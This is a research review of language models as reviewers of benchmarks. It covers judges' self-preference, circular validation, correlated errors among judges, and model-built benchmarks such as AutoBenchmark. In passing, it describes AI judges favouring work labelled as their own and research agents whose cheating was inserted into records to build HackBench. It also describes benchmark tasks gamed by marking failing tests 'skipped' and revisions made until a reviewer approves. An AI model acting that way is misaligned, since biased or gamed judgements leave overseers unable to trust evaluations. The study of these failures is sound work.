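*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, while a small Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points lower. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjustment for quality and for each judge's strictness, the average self-preference was effectively zero (0.003 points).

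That figure leaves out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. With them included, the estimate is 0.18 and statistically significant, but a different analysis of all ten judges, which let the effect vary between them, found no significant effect. Chae and colleagues consider the result evidence against familiarity, because each model had recognisable habits in what it chose. However, each element had the same wording whichever model chose it, and Awuni and colleagues measured wording. Both results could hold if models favour familiar phrasing but not familiar choices.

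The researchers then told each judge that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whichever model made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

A follow-up experiment comes closer to reviewing papers. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model rewrote them in a uniform style. The judges then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 on a conference-style review form. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24 but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Whether the judge had actually written the proposal had almost no effect (0.01).

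The last figure shows the effect of labels, but it can't reveal favouritism already present in the unlabelled scores. The researchers compared proposals in pairs, one by the judge and one by another model, whose overall scores without labels differed by at most 0.5. If a judge overrates its own proposals by half a point, it will give them the same scores as slightly better proposals by other models, and the matching will pair them up.

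Hiding authorship is therefore worthwhile, but it is harder for a benchmark than for a story. A reviewer needs to be told that a model wrote the tasks, because this affects how carefully people should have checked them, but it doesn't need to be told which model. Where the paper describes how the tasks were written, an editor could replace every model name with a neutral code such as "Model X". "Another language model" would be a poor substitute, because six of the ten judges in Chae and colleagues' first experiment lowered scores under that label and raised them under the "own" label.

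Rewriting the text goes further and removes familiar phrasing, but it can also change the facts in a benchmark paper. If "two authors checked 50 answers" becomes "the authors checked the answers", the paper loses details that the reviewer needs to apply the rubric. Rewriting the tasks is worse, because the reviewer would then assess questions that aren't in the benchmark. There may also be little self-preference to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the setup of an earlier study of rewriting and controlled for uncertainty, two of the three judges for which they list results showed no self-preference.

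### Four routes into a benchmark review

Self-preference could most obviously arise when a model from the reviewer's family wrote the benchmark paper. The closest evidence comes from Chae and colleagues' experiment with proposals, in which labels affected judgments of model-written research text. None of the experiments described here used benchmark papers, so self-preference for them is still a conjecture, though the results on familiar phrasing in chat answers make it plausible.

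A second possibility is that a related model wrote the tasks or the answer key. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write new benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. A panel, usually of ten models, then answered the 14,893 questions left after filtering. Models' scores on questions written by their own family differed only modestly from their scores on other questions, and were not always higher.

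This experiment measures whether a benchmark favours models from its maker's family, not whether a reviewer from that family would rate it too highly. Zheng and colleagues' formula for the family advantage has the same weakness as the simpler method above. It compares a model's accuracy on its own family's questions with its accuracy on other families' questions, so a family that writes easy questions appears to give itself an advantage.

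Existing ratings of model-made benchmarks don't establish whether models favour their own. SPM-Bench has no questions from a second model family, and the two models that rated AutoSciBench's model-made benchmarks also generated them. A crossed comparison would test whether each model rates its own benchmarks higher than the other model does, relative to how both rate the rest.

Third, the benchmark's grader may be a model from the reviewer's own family. Pombal and colleagues found that a grader can raise or lower its own family's scores, so a reviewer should treat the choice of grader as a possible defect. Researchers have not tested whether a reviewer overlooks this defect when the grader is from the reviewer's own family.

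*AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) combines the second and third routes. Twelve models take turns writing tasks. For each task, all twelve vote on whether it is good enough, answer it, and score every answer, including their own. Models with higher scores get more weight as judges, so a model that overrates itself also gains influence.

With twelve models, this feedback is weak. If a model gives its own answers an extra point, its average score rises by about 0.08 because it starts with a twelfth of the weight. If scores are around 4, its weight as a judge rises by only about 2%. An extra 0.08 could still change the order of two closely matched models. Loi and colleagues don't measure self-preference.

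Finally, a reviewer might favour a benchmark that ranks its family high. A model that reviews the text can see the ranking, since the paper usually contains a table of results. In SPM-Bench, GPT-5.5 had the lowest score of any model in the results and was also the strictest rater, but Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score and was the second strictest. GPT-5.5 also gave its highest rating to the correctness of the answers, which would be surprising if it was marking the questions down because it disagreed with the answer key.

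With four raters and one benchmark, the pattern could easily be chance, so this route is also a conjecture. As a simple test, researchers could give a model two copies of the same benchmark paper, with the names of the best and worst models swapped in the results of one copy, and compare the scores it gives them.

### Panels of several families

When some traces of authorship can't be removed, the usual remedy is to average the verdicts of judges from several model families. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as the individual judges and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The improvement came mainly from including good judges and less from the variety of families, so adding a weak model for diversity may not help much.

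The mix of families on a panel still affects its results. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, panels with one judge from the same family as one of the two candidates disagreed with a balanced panel of four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Disagreement can also have causes other than favouritism. An all-Gemma panel differed from the balanced one in 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because Gemma tended to choose whichever answer came first.

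Averaging the judges' scores also spreads self-preference across the families on the panel without removing it. Suppose five judges, each from a different family, add 0.3 points to benchmarks made by their own family. A benchmark made by one of those families gains a small advantage of 0.06 points in its average score, while one made by people or by a family outside the panel gains nothing.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a stricter rule, which is to reserve one model family for evaluation and never use it in the systems under test. It also warns that the bias may persist because different families learn from overlapping data. For benchmark review, developers would also have to avoid using the reserved family to write tasks or grade answers, which a reviewer can't enforce for benchmarks made by others.

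A more practical version is to leave out any judge whose model family helped make the benchmark. Different benchmarks are then rated by different panels, and the panels can differ in leniency by more than the bias that the rule removes. SPM-Bench's overall quality averages 4.20 with all four raters, 4.32 without GPT-5.5, and 4.02 without Qwen 3.6 Max. To make such scores comparable, all the judges would first have to rate a common set of benchmarks that none of their families helped make, so that researchers could measure and subtract each judge's leniency.

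## Circularity: when the reviewer depends on what it reviews

A reviewer from an unrelated model family has no relatives to favour, but its verdict on a benchmark can still be circular. This means that the verdict rests on something that the reviewer itself, or a model like it, produced or validated. It can happen in three ways:

- In the validation loop, people trust a model as a reviewer because it scored well on benchmarks, and the model then judges benchmarks.
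- In the knowledge loop, a model accepts a wrong answer key because it would have written the same wrong answer.
- In the optimisation loop, authors or agents revise a benchmark until the reviewer approves it.

Favouritism towards one's own output can make all of these worse, but none of them depends on it.

### The validation loop

Suppose a team needs a model to audit science benchmarks and picks whichever of two candidates scores higher on an existing set of 1,000 questions. The answer key is wrong for 100 of them. Model A answers 95% of the other 900 correctly and never repeats one of the key's mistakes. Model B answers only 90% of the 900 correctly, but it repeats the key's mistake on 60 of the 100:

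| | Matches with the key on 900 sound questions | Matches on 100 questions with a wrong key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 855 | 0 | 85.5% |
| Model B | 810 | 60 | 87.0% |

The team picks B, which answers fewer questions correctly and shares more of the benchmark's mistakes. If B then audits those questions, it will probably accept 60 of the 100 wrong answers. This problem arises only with errors that a model would make too. A typing error such as 180 for 108 doesn't cause it, because neither model would repeat the error.

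MT-Bench is a set of chat questions that researchers often use with model judges. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked these references and found that 15 of them (37.5%) either gave a wrong answer or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. Selecting a judge for its agreement with those references would reward it for repeating GPT-4's errors.

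### The knowledge loop

The auditor could catch the wrong "royal palace" key in MMMU-Pro because it recognised the painting. Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a judge depends on such knowledge. They studied the grading of models' answers, but a judge without a reliable key has the same problem when auditing a benchmark. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. Six models answered these questions and 40 from MT-Bench, whose reference answers the researchers had corrected. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one.

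GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly. On the questions it couldn't answer, its judgements were only as good as the reference answer it used. When it had to choose the correct answer from two, its agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.16 with its own answer as the reference and 0.86 with what was apparently a human-written one. Human-written references improved every judge, and a small Qwen model with them could judge better than GPT-4o without them.

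Krumdick and colleagues also tried references that people had deliberately made wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. The judges evidently often accepted the wrong reference. A task auditor usually sees the answer key next to the question, so it might accept a wrong key even when it could have worked out the right answer. Having the auditor solve the task before it sees the key would be an easy precaution, though the study did not test this.

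A reviewer misses a wrong answer key only if it gives the same wrong answer. If the key has the wrong answer "royal palace" and the reviewer gives a different wrong answer, "private home", it will still flag the task, and a person who checks it can find the error. So it matters how often two models give the same wrong answer to a question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured this on questions from ten benchmarks, which 38 models each answered five times. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They then adjusted for chance, including the tendency of some wrong answers to attract almost every model, so that 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

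The most useful result concerns the choice of a second reviewer. Tieman and Markou estimated how differently two models write from how well a compression program could shrink their texts together. The pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167 on the scale, and the pairs that wrote most differently averaged 0.086. Sorting the pairs by similarity of meaning instead gave almost equal averages (0.141 and 0.139). A team could run this comparison before choosing its reviewers, but the relationship is modest, and even the pairs that wrote most differently shared more wrong answers than chance would give.

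### What a second reviewer adds

A second model helps with the knowledge loop only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) gave an early warning about this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) summarises its finding that language models often make similar errors, and that the similarity grows as the models become more capable.

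If two reviewers each miss a share p of the defects, and r is the correlation between their errors across the defective tasks, then

share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With r = 0 the reviewers err independently, and with r = 1 they miss exactly the same defects. Suppose a benchmark has 100 defects and each reviewer misses 40 of them:

| Error correlation | Defects that both miss | Defects that at least one catches |
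|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 72 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |

In the middle row, 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. The second reviewer catches only 12 of the 40 defects the first one missed, half as many as an independent reviewer would.

Nobody seems to have measured r for reviews of benchmarks, but several studies have measured it for other judgements. Hossain and colleagues had models pick the better of two answers. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models judged questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check e-commerce labels. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the errors of agents that answered forecasting questions.

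| Study | Models compared | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | Copies of the same model | 0.68 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |
| *SynthAVE* | Judges from the same family | 0.53 |
| Kohli | Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | Judges from different families | 0.34 |
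| Hossain and colleagues | A frontier model and a small open model | 0.07 |

The three frontier models in the second row come from different developers, and each was right 91–93% of the time. If each errs in 8% of cases, two independent models would err together in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives about 4.8%, more than seven times as many (Hossain and colleagues report a factor of 7.7). Shared difficulty seems to explain little of the correlation. When the researchers adjusted for how hard the questions were, as measured by how the small open models did, the average correlation between frontier models on this dataset barely changed. They don't know the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found that three developers' models made very similar forecasting errors, suggests overlapping training data, similar later training on human feedback, and similar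 architectures as possible causes.

The last row of the table suggests that a small open model could be nearly as useful a second reviewer as another frontier model, at a much lower price. Suppose the small model misses 70 of the 100 defects and each frontier model misses 40. With an error correlation of 0.07, the small model and a frontier model would both miss about 30. Two frontier models with a correlation of 0.56 would both miss about 29. The small model would probably raise more false alarms, though.

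Adding more reviewers of the same kind provides little extra information. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

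Shared errors also undermine the popular practice of saving experts' time by showing them only the cases on which two models disagree. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Autoresearch* when they built HackBench, a benchmark on spotting cheating by AI research agents. They had a model insert cheating into records of honest work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then checked whether each insertion really was cheating and whether the rest of the record still fitted, and people reviewed the cases on which the two disagreed. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers would catch 48 of the 100 real defects, only one would catch another 24, and both would miss 28. People who reviewed only the disagreements would never see those 28, unless somebody also sampled the tasks that both models approved.

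### Revising until the reviewer approves

Developers could game BetterBench by targeting the easy criteria. Reuel and colleagues reply that the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that meets no criteria. This is convincing for a licence or a contact address, which helps users whatever the developer's motive. It is less convincing for criteria that reward an explanation, because a developer can earn the points with a paragraph that defends a bad metric. A benchmark that meets no criteria is also too easy a comparison. A developer with a spare week could comment the code or recheck the answer key, and the rubric rewards only the comments.

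A model reviewer makes gaming easier because it can respond within minutes, as often as anyone asks. In 2024, NeurIPS tested a model as an assistant for the checklist that authors complete for their papers. An author who gets such feedback can run the experiment that the model flagged as missing, or reword the checklist answer until the model stops flagging it.

A developer with no skill at rewording can still get a bad benchmark approved by resubmitting it. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a bad benchmark 10% of the time, and its verdicts on successive versions are independent. A developer who submits ten versions without fixing anything has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ chance of at least one approval, or about 65%. One model's verdicts on similar versions won't be fully independent, which lowers the figure, but tailoring each revision to the reviewer's objections can raise it.

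The closest evidence for benchmark papers comes from another experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write sections of research papers, using its score on a rubric as the reward. They also scored it on two other rubrics, with sections by human authors set at 10:

| | First rubric (used in training) | Second rubric | Third rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
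| After the first round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |

Training raised the model's score above the human authors' on the rubric it was trained on, but lowered its score sharply on a second rubric and left it unchanged on a third. A further round of training that included the second rubric restored the score there. In a small blind comparison on sections from their own papers, the researchers then preferred the trained model's version to the original model's by 16 to 2. Optimising for a rubric can therefore improve writing, but a higher score on that rubric is poor evidence of improvement.

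### AutoBenchmark, where one model has every role

*Aligning Autoresearch* also contains the fullest experiment on the optimisation loop for benchmarks themselves. In AutoBenchmark, an AI agent builds a benchmark for research agents and revises it over ten iterations. Each version has ten tasks. An iteration runs as follows:

1. The agent states what the benchmark should measure, compares at least three designs, stores its sources, and writes the tasks, the grading criteria, the reference answers and a solution to each task.
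2. The system runs the agent's own solutions through the grader. If they score below 0.9 out of 1, the agent has to make repairs.
3. Two models attempt the tasks.
4. Five model judges review the benchmark.
5. The next iteration starts from the best version so far, which is the one with the lowest score for the stronger of the two models among those that all five judges passed.

Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, builds the benchmark, grades the answers and serves as all five judges. It is also the stronger of the two models that attempt the tasks; the other is a smaller relative, Muse Glimmer. Most of the paper's contributors work at Meta.

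Each judge applies one criterion:

| Criterion | What a benchmark has to do to pass |
|---|---|
| Construct validity | Measure the research ability it claims to measure, not a stand-in or a quirk of the grader |
| Correctness | Have correct materials, reference answers and score calculations, and leak no answers |
| Feasibility | Be solvable by a stronger agent with the evidence and resources supplied |
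| Usefulness | Reward progress that would carry over to scientific work, or reveal something valuable about research agents |
| Overall | Be a credible design for publication, with no serious red flags |

Without the feasibility judge, the agent could succeed by making the tasks impossible. The judges work separately, and each must cite at least three files and fail any important claim that the stored sources don't support. From the second iteration on, another judge checks whether an independent author would have made each revision without seeing the models' answers. This should stop the agent from adding traps for two particular models.

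The judges found defects that the scores alone could not reveal. In one version, the answers had leaked into files that the models could read. In another, two tasks were textbook programming bugs that the models had probably memorised. A third version cited a chapter of a book on causal inference, but the stored file was the home page of a school of public health. When the agent worked without human direction, Muse Spark got a perfect score on each of the first three versions. The first version failed all five criteria, and no version passed them all until the fourth.

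People could give the agent no direction, a single sentence about what to measure, or a detailed specification with selected source material. One of the resulting benchmarks, Rebuttal Bench, tests whether a model can tell if an author's reply resolves a peer reviewer's concern. The table shows scores out of 100 on the selected versions, so lower means harder:

| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
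|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent chose the subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence (Rebuttal Bench) | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification (Rebuttal Bench) | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The detailed specification made a large difference and the single sentence made little, except for Claude Opus 5. In another run, on bugs that quietly make model training worse, progress stalled after five iterations. Li and colleagues then split the run in two and had a person give one half three instructions: set longer jobs, use complete code files, and grade how the repaired program behaves. Muse Spark's score on the selected version was 64.2 with these instructions and 88.1 without them.

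These are small experiments. The row without human direction comes from one run of ten tasks on a subject the agent chose, so some of its difference from Rebuttal Bench could be due to the subject. Being harder also doesn't make a benchmark better, so the judges' verdicts matter a great deal.

Nvidia's Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 provide the outside check. The agent never saw their results, so it couldn't tailor the tasks to them, and the results confirm that the detailed specification produced a benchmark that is hard for other models too. But a model can score low because a task is hard or because the reference answer is wrong, and these results don't show which. Testing the agent's own solutions doesn't show this either, because the same agent wrote the solutions, the grading criteria and the reference answers. A high score shows that the three are consistent but is only weak evidence that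 they are right. Li and colleagues report no human audit of the judges' verdicts or the finished answer keys.

A Rebuttal Bench task printed in the paper shows why such an audit would be worthwhile. The human peer reviewer wrote that the authors' answers were satisfactory, but the agent's reference answer marks two of the concerns as only partly resolved and a third as unresolved. A model that sides with the peer reviewer loses points. The agent may well be right, since peer reviewers sometimes accept incomplete answers. Still, its reference answer contradicts the expert who raised the concerns, and only copies of the same model have confirmed it. If many of the reference answers are like this, models score low partly because they disagree with Muse Spark.

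The other comes from Graveyard Bench, which is meant to test whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. According to the paper, its tasks request ten hypotheses without naming the failed idea. But the printed task names the idea (lockable storage for pesticides, to prevent self-poisoning), includes the trial in which it failed, and has the model judge whether the trial refutes it. The instructions even include a reminder that a plausible mechanism does not outweigh a large trial with a null result. This tests whether a model can read a trial report, which is a different ability. The task may come from a different run than the one the paper describes, but a human expert would notice the mismatch within minutes.

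### Human review is circular too

A defender of model reviewers could object that people do the same thing. BetterBench, for example, treated its own rubric as a kind of benchmark, checked it against its own criteria, and reported that it met all of those that applied. The same people chose the criteria, built the rubric and judged it. Their pass is weak evidence because people tend to choose criteria that match how they already work, although a failure would have exposed a standard they didn't follow themselves. Anything they didn't think of would be missing from both the rubric and the check.

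Human experts also share blind spots. The nine experts who reviewed ScienceAgentBench all missed the drug-name defect, and the mathematicians who vetted FrontierMath missed far more errors than Epoch had estimated.

Human review has these loops too, as the objection says, but they seem to be weaker. Kohli's data include 100 human labels for each item, so the models can be compared with people. On three datasets, the nine models amounted to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while the corresponding figures for people were 4.0 to 5.8. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the majority of the human labels defines the right answer. If most people make the same mistake, a model that avoids it is marked wrong.

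Human reviewers also change from one benchmark to the next. A chemist with a mistaken belief about drug names will affect only the few benchmarks they review. If one popular model reviewed every new benchmark paper, the same blind spot could affect all of them. BetterBench also revised its rubric after stakeholders commented on it, which was a stronger check than applying the rubric to BetterBench itself.

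### What breaks a circle

Circularity is harmless when outside evidence could easily contradict the reviewer. Suppose a model writes in a benchmark's documentation that the licence is in a certain file, and a copy of the same model confirms it. A program can open the file and check. Circularity is likely to cause harm when the builder and the reviewer make the same systematic mistake and nothing else in the process could reveal it, as with an answer key in a subject that neither model knows well.

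The easiest outside check is to run the code. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) uses agents to build software benchmarks from a written description. One language model reviews the plan and another revises it until the reviewer accepts, so this is also an optimisation loop. But the system also reruns each task's programs in a fresh environment instead of relying on the agent's report. Of the 198 tasks the agents completed, 108 had failed at least one rerun, often because they depended on software left over from the agent's work. The agents could then repair them, and 180 of the 198 (91%) eventually met all the criteria the researchers checked.

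Running a program reveals only what that program can detect, and here the agents also wrote the checks. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 tasks by hand and found six in which the combined check for a correct solution missed special cases. For example, a repair could pass by marking the failing test as "skipped". Three of the 40 were not valid tasks. In one, the test ran without trouble but had nothing to do with the reported problem.

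A benchmark's authors can confirm errors of meaning because they know what they intended, and BenchGuard's 12 findings in ScienceAgentBench gained their credibility this way. But authors can confirm only the defects they are shown, not those the reviewer missed. They may also share the reviewer's mistake or be reluctant to admit an error. Subject experts with no stake in the benchmark don't have that reluctance, but they cost more.

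The most demanding anchor is the prediction of real-world performance. If a reviewer approves one bookkeeping benchmark and rejects another, the approved one should better predict which models make fewer mistakes in real accounts. Whether a model made a mistake doesn't depend on what any reviewer believes, so this is the only one of the three anchors that tests construct validity directly. The test is slow, and neither AutoBenchmark nor BenchMeUp was tested this way.

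AI reviewers will always need some outside evidence. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a model judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the amount of trusted data needed by more than half. The proof concerns evaluating models rather than reviewing benchmarks, but an AI reviewer of a benchmark for the strongest models is in a similar position. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and identify which errors the judges share. In a task audit, a list of confirmed defects could serve this purpose, as long as the list didn't come only from the reviewers' own flags.

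### When a developer's model reviews the benchmarks that rank it

A company that sells a model has an interest in the benchmarks that rank it. If the company also uses the model to review those benchmarks, it can gain an advantage even if every verdict is correct.

Suppose two models, A and B, each solve 900 of 1,000 tasks. Each fails 20 tasks because the tests are defective, and 8 of those are the same for both, so there are 32 defective tasks in total. A's developer audits only the tasks that A failed, finds all 20 defective ones among them and has them removed:

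| Tasks removed | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900/1,000 = 90.0% | 900/1,000 = 90.0% |
| The 20 defective tasks that A failed | 900/980 = 91.8% | 888/980 = 90.6% |
| All 32 defective tasks | 888/968 = 91.7% | 888/968 = 91.7% |

Every removal was justified, but A now leads by 1.2 points because B had passed 12 of the removed tasks. Selecting tasks for review by one model's failures, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, can therefore introduce bias even when nobody intends to cheat. Choosing tasks at random, or including the failures of every model on the leaderboard, avoids this. A developer can also introduce bias when it decides which benchmarks to audit and whether to publish an audit that makes its own model look worse.

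A conflict of interest doesn't always favour the developer. AutoBenchmark keeps the version on which Muse Spark does worst, so ranking models by the result would put Meta's own model at a disadvantage. On the version of Rebuttal Bench with the detailed specification, Muse Spark scored 22 points below Claude Opus 5, and some of that gap probably comes from the selection. On HackBench, which the same researchers built, Claude Opus 5 also came first, ahead of the best Muse model. No study described here has tested how a developer's model would behave when reviewing an established leaderboard with money at stake.

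Using a competitor's model as the reviewer would remove the developer's influence over the verdict, though the competitor has interests of its own. It would help less with the knowledge loop. The error correlation of 0.56 was between models from three rival developers, so if one company's model accepts a wrong answer key, the others may well accept it too.

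## How model reviewers compare with expert reviewers

Experts are the usual standard for judging a model reviewer, but they often disagree about benchmarks. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters*, in which 29 specialists in machine learning and natural language processing examined 445 benchmark papers for construct validity.

### How 29 experts judged 445 benchmark papers

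The researchers started with 46,114 papers published at six conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then read each title and abstract. It excluded papers that didn't create a benchmark for language models, were mainly about something else, or needed audio or video. The experts read the remaining 522 papers and kept 445.

People made the final decision on every paper the model kept, so they could correct any mistake except the removal of a paper that belonged. To see how often that happened, the researchers classified 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine that belonged, a recall of 89%. With only nine such papers, the true recall could plausibly be from about 57% to 98%. If it was 89%, the model wrongly removed about 55 papers from the full set.

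This check is also one of the few direct comparisons between a model and people on benchmark papers. On the first question, whether the paper creates a new benchmark, GPT-4o mini disagreed with the human label for 14 of the 50 papers (Cohen's kappa of about 0.43). On the overall decision to keep or exclude a paper, it disagreed only three times (kappa of about 0.81). Most of the mistakes on the first question didn't change the final decision, presumably because later questions excluded the same papers.

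For the main review, one expert in the relevant area completed a long questionnaire on each paper. Two experts did this independently for a random sample of 46 papers. The average agreement of 68.1%, mentioned earlier, hides large differences between questions. The researchers also report the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which assumes that someone guessing would choose each of the k possible answers equally often:

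kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For a yes/no question with 80% agreement, this gives (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. The average over all questions was 0.52.

| Question about the benchmark paper | Agreement | Brennan–Prediger kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the benchmark publicly available? | 95.1% | 0.94 |
| Do the claims match the scope of the definition? | 92.7% | 0.85 |
| Does the paper report human performance? | 80.5% | 0.61 |
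| Does it compare its results with similar benchmarks? | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| Do the authors assess their benchmark's validity? | 53.7% | 0.31 |
| Does it explicitly define what it measures? | 53.7% | 0.07 |
| How closely do the tasks resemble real use? | 31.7% | 0.15 |

Experts agreed only slightly more often than a coin toss would predict on whether a paper defines what it measures. This is surprising because the question only asks whether something is in the paper, which seems easy even for a model. According to the review, 78.2% of the papers include a definition. Two raters who each said "yes" that often at random would agree 66% of the time, more often than the experts did. Matching one expert on this question would therefore be little evidence that a model can answer it well.

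On the question about claims, the experts answered "yes" for about 96% of papers. Two raters who said "yes" that often at random would agree about 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that chance agreement, so the experts' kappa would be only about 0.04. The researchers reasonably chose the Brennan–Prediger version to avoid this effect, but a value of 0.85 on it doesn't show that the experts could recognise the rare paper whose claims went too far.

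The review found weaknesses in almost every paper. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. Two experts answered the question about that evidence differently almost half the time, so a model's count of such papers could differ a lot from 53.4% without being worse.

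### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how consistently it accepts or rejects papers by sending some submissions to two independent committees. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), in 2014 each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. If both had accepted 23.5% of papers at random, each would have accepted 23.5% of the papers the other accepted.

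*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees in 2021 reached different decisions on 23.0% of the papers. At that year's acceptance rate of 22.7%, committees deciding at random would have differed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees therefore disagreed about 35% less often than chance would predict, which is a Cohen's kappa of about 0.35. If a rejection and a borderline acceptance count as consistent, the share of conflicting decisions falls to 16.0%.

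Individual reviewers are about as consistent. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compared individual reviewers' scores at ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference, with the average of the other reviewers' scores for the same paper. Agreement on whether a paper deserved at least 6 out of 10 had a kappa of 0.34.

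These figures are for research papers in general. Agreement may be lower for benchmark papers, because the chairs of the NeurIPS track consider the merit of such papers highly subjective. A model that reached a kappa of 0.35 with a committee's decisions would do about as well as a second committee. The same kappa would be poor on a factual question, such as whether a benchmark has a licence.

### Experts who saw the model's scores first

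In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a model to help score medical benchmarks. Their rubric, MedCheck, has 46 criteria, the same number as BetterBench, but many are specific to medicine, such as whether a benchmark follows recognised medical standards, protects patients' privacy and tests whether a model can express uncertainty. A benchmark gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion. The researchers narrowed 482 publications to 56 benchmarks, partly by citations and acceptance at leading venues.

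For each benchmark, a version of GPT-4o with web search received the criteria, the paper and the documentation, and drafted a score and an explanation for every criterion. Three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics then checked the drafts against public sources and set the final scores. They had to cite evidence, and had to give the lower score if the documentation was vague.

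The three reviewers had a week to study the criteria, then met to agree on how to apply them. Before the main phase, all three scored the same five benchmarks and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 (Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters). In the main phase, each benchmark had only one reviewer, and doubtful cases were discussed at a weekly meeting. The paper's main text gives a different impression by describing a panel of three reviewing the scores.

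The 0.78 therefore measures agreement between people on 230 judgements (5 benchmarks × 46 criteria) and doesn't measure the model's performance. Chen and colleagues describe the scoring in detail but don't report how often the experts changed a draft score. They say the model "inevitably exhibited hallucinations" despite strict instructions, but they don't count them.

Even if they had reported how often the final scores matched the drafts, the figure would overstate the model's reliability. Suppose an expert working blind would give the same score as the model on 60 of 100 judgements. The expert sees the draft first, however, and keeps it in half of the other 40 cases. If a is the blind agreement and d is the share of potential disagreements in which the expert keeps the draft, then

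measured agreement = a + d × (1 − a) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

If the three scores are equally common, kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.70 even though the model is no better. Drafts can also inflate agreement between people, since two experts who see the same draft may agree only because both kept it. Chen and colleagues mention giving the experts drafts only in the main phase, so drafts probably didn't inflate the 0.78.

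They anticipated this objection and call their design "Assisted-Verification". They argue that experts who search long documents alone get tired and miss things, while checking a passage the model has found is a factual task that leaves little room for bias. In the example, some of the 20 drafts that the expert kept may indeed have been right.

This argument is good for a licence or a privacy statement. It is weaker for a criterion such as whether the tasks realistically simulate clinical settings, because reviewers can all find the relevant passage and still disagree about how much it is worth. It also doesn't help when a draft lists something as missing, because the expert still has to search the documents. That matters because Chen and colleagues' most striking result is that 49 of the 56 benchmarks (88%) don't address contamination.

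Hiding the drafts for a random fifth of the benchmarks would have taken little extra work, and would have shown how often the experts deferred to the model and how often the model found something they would have missed.

### Matching human reviews and scores

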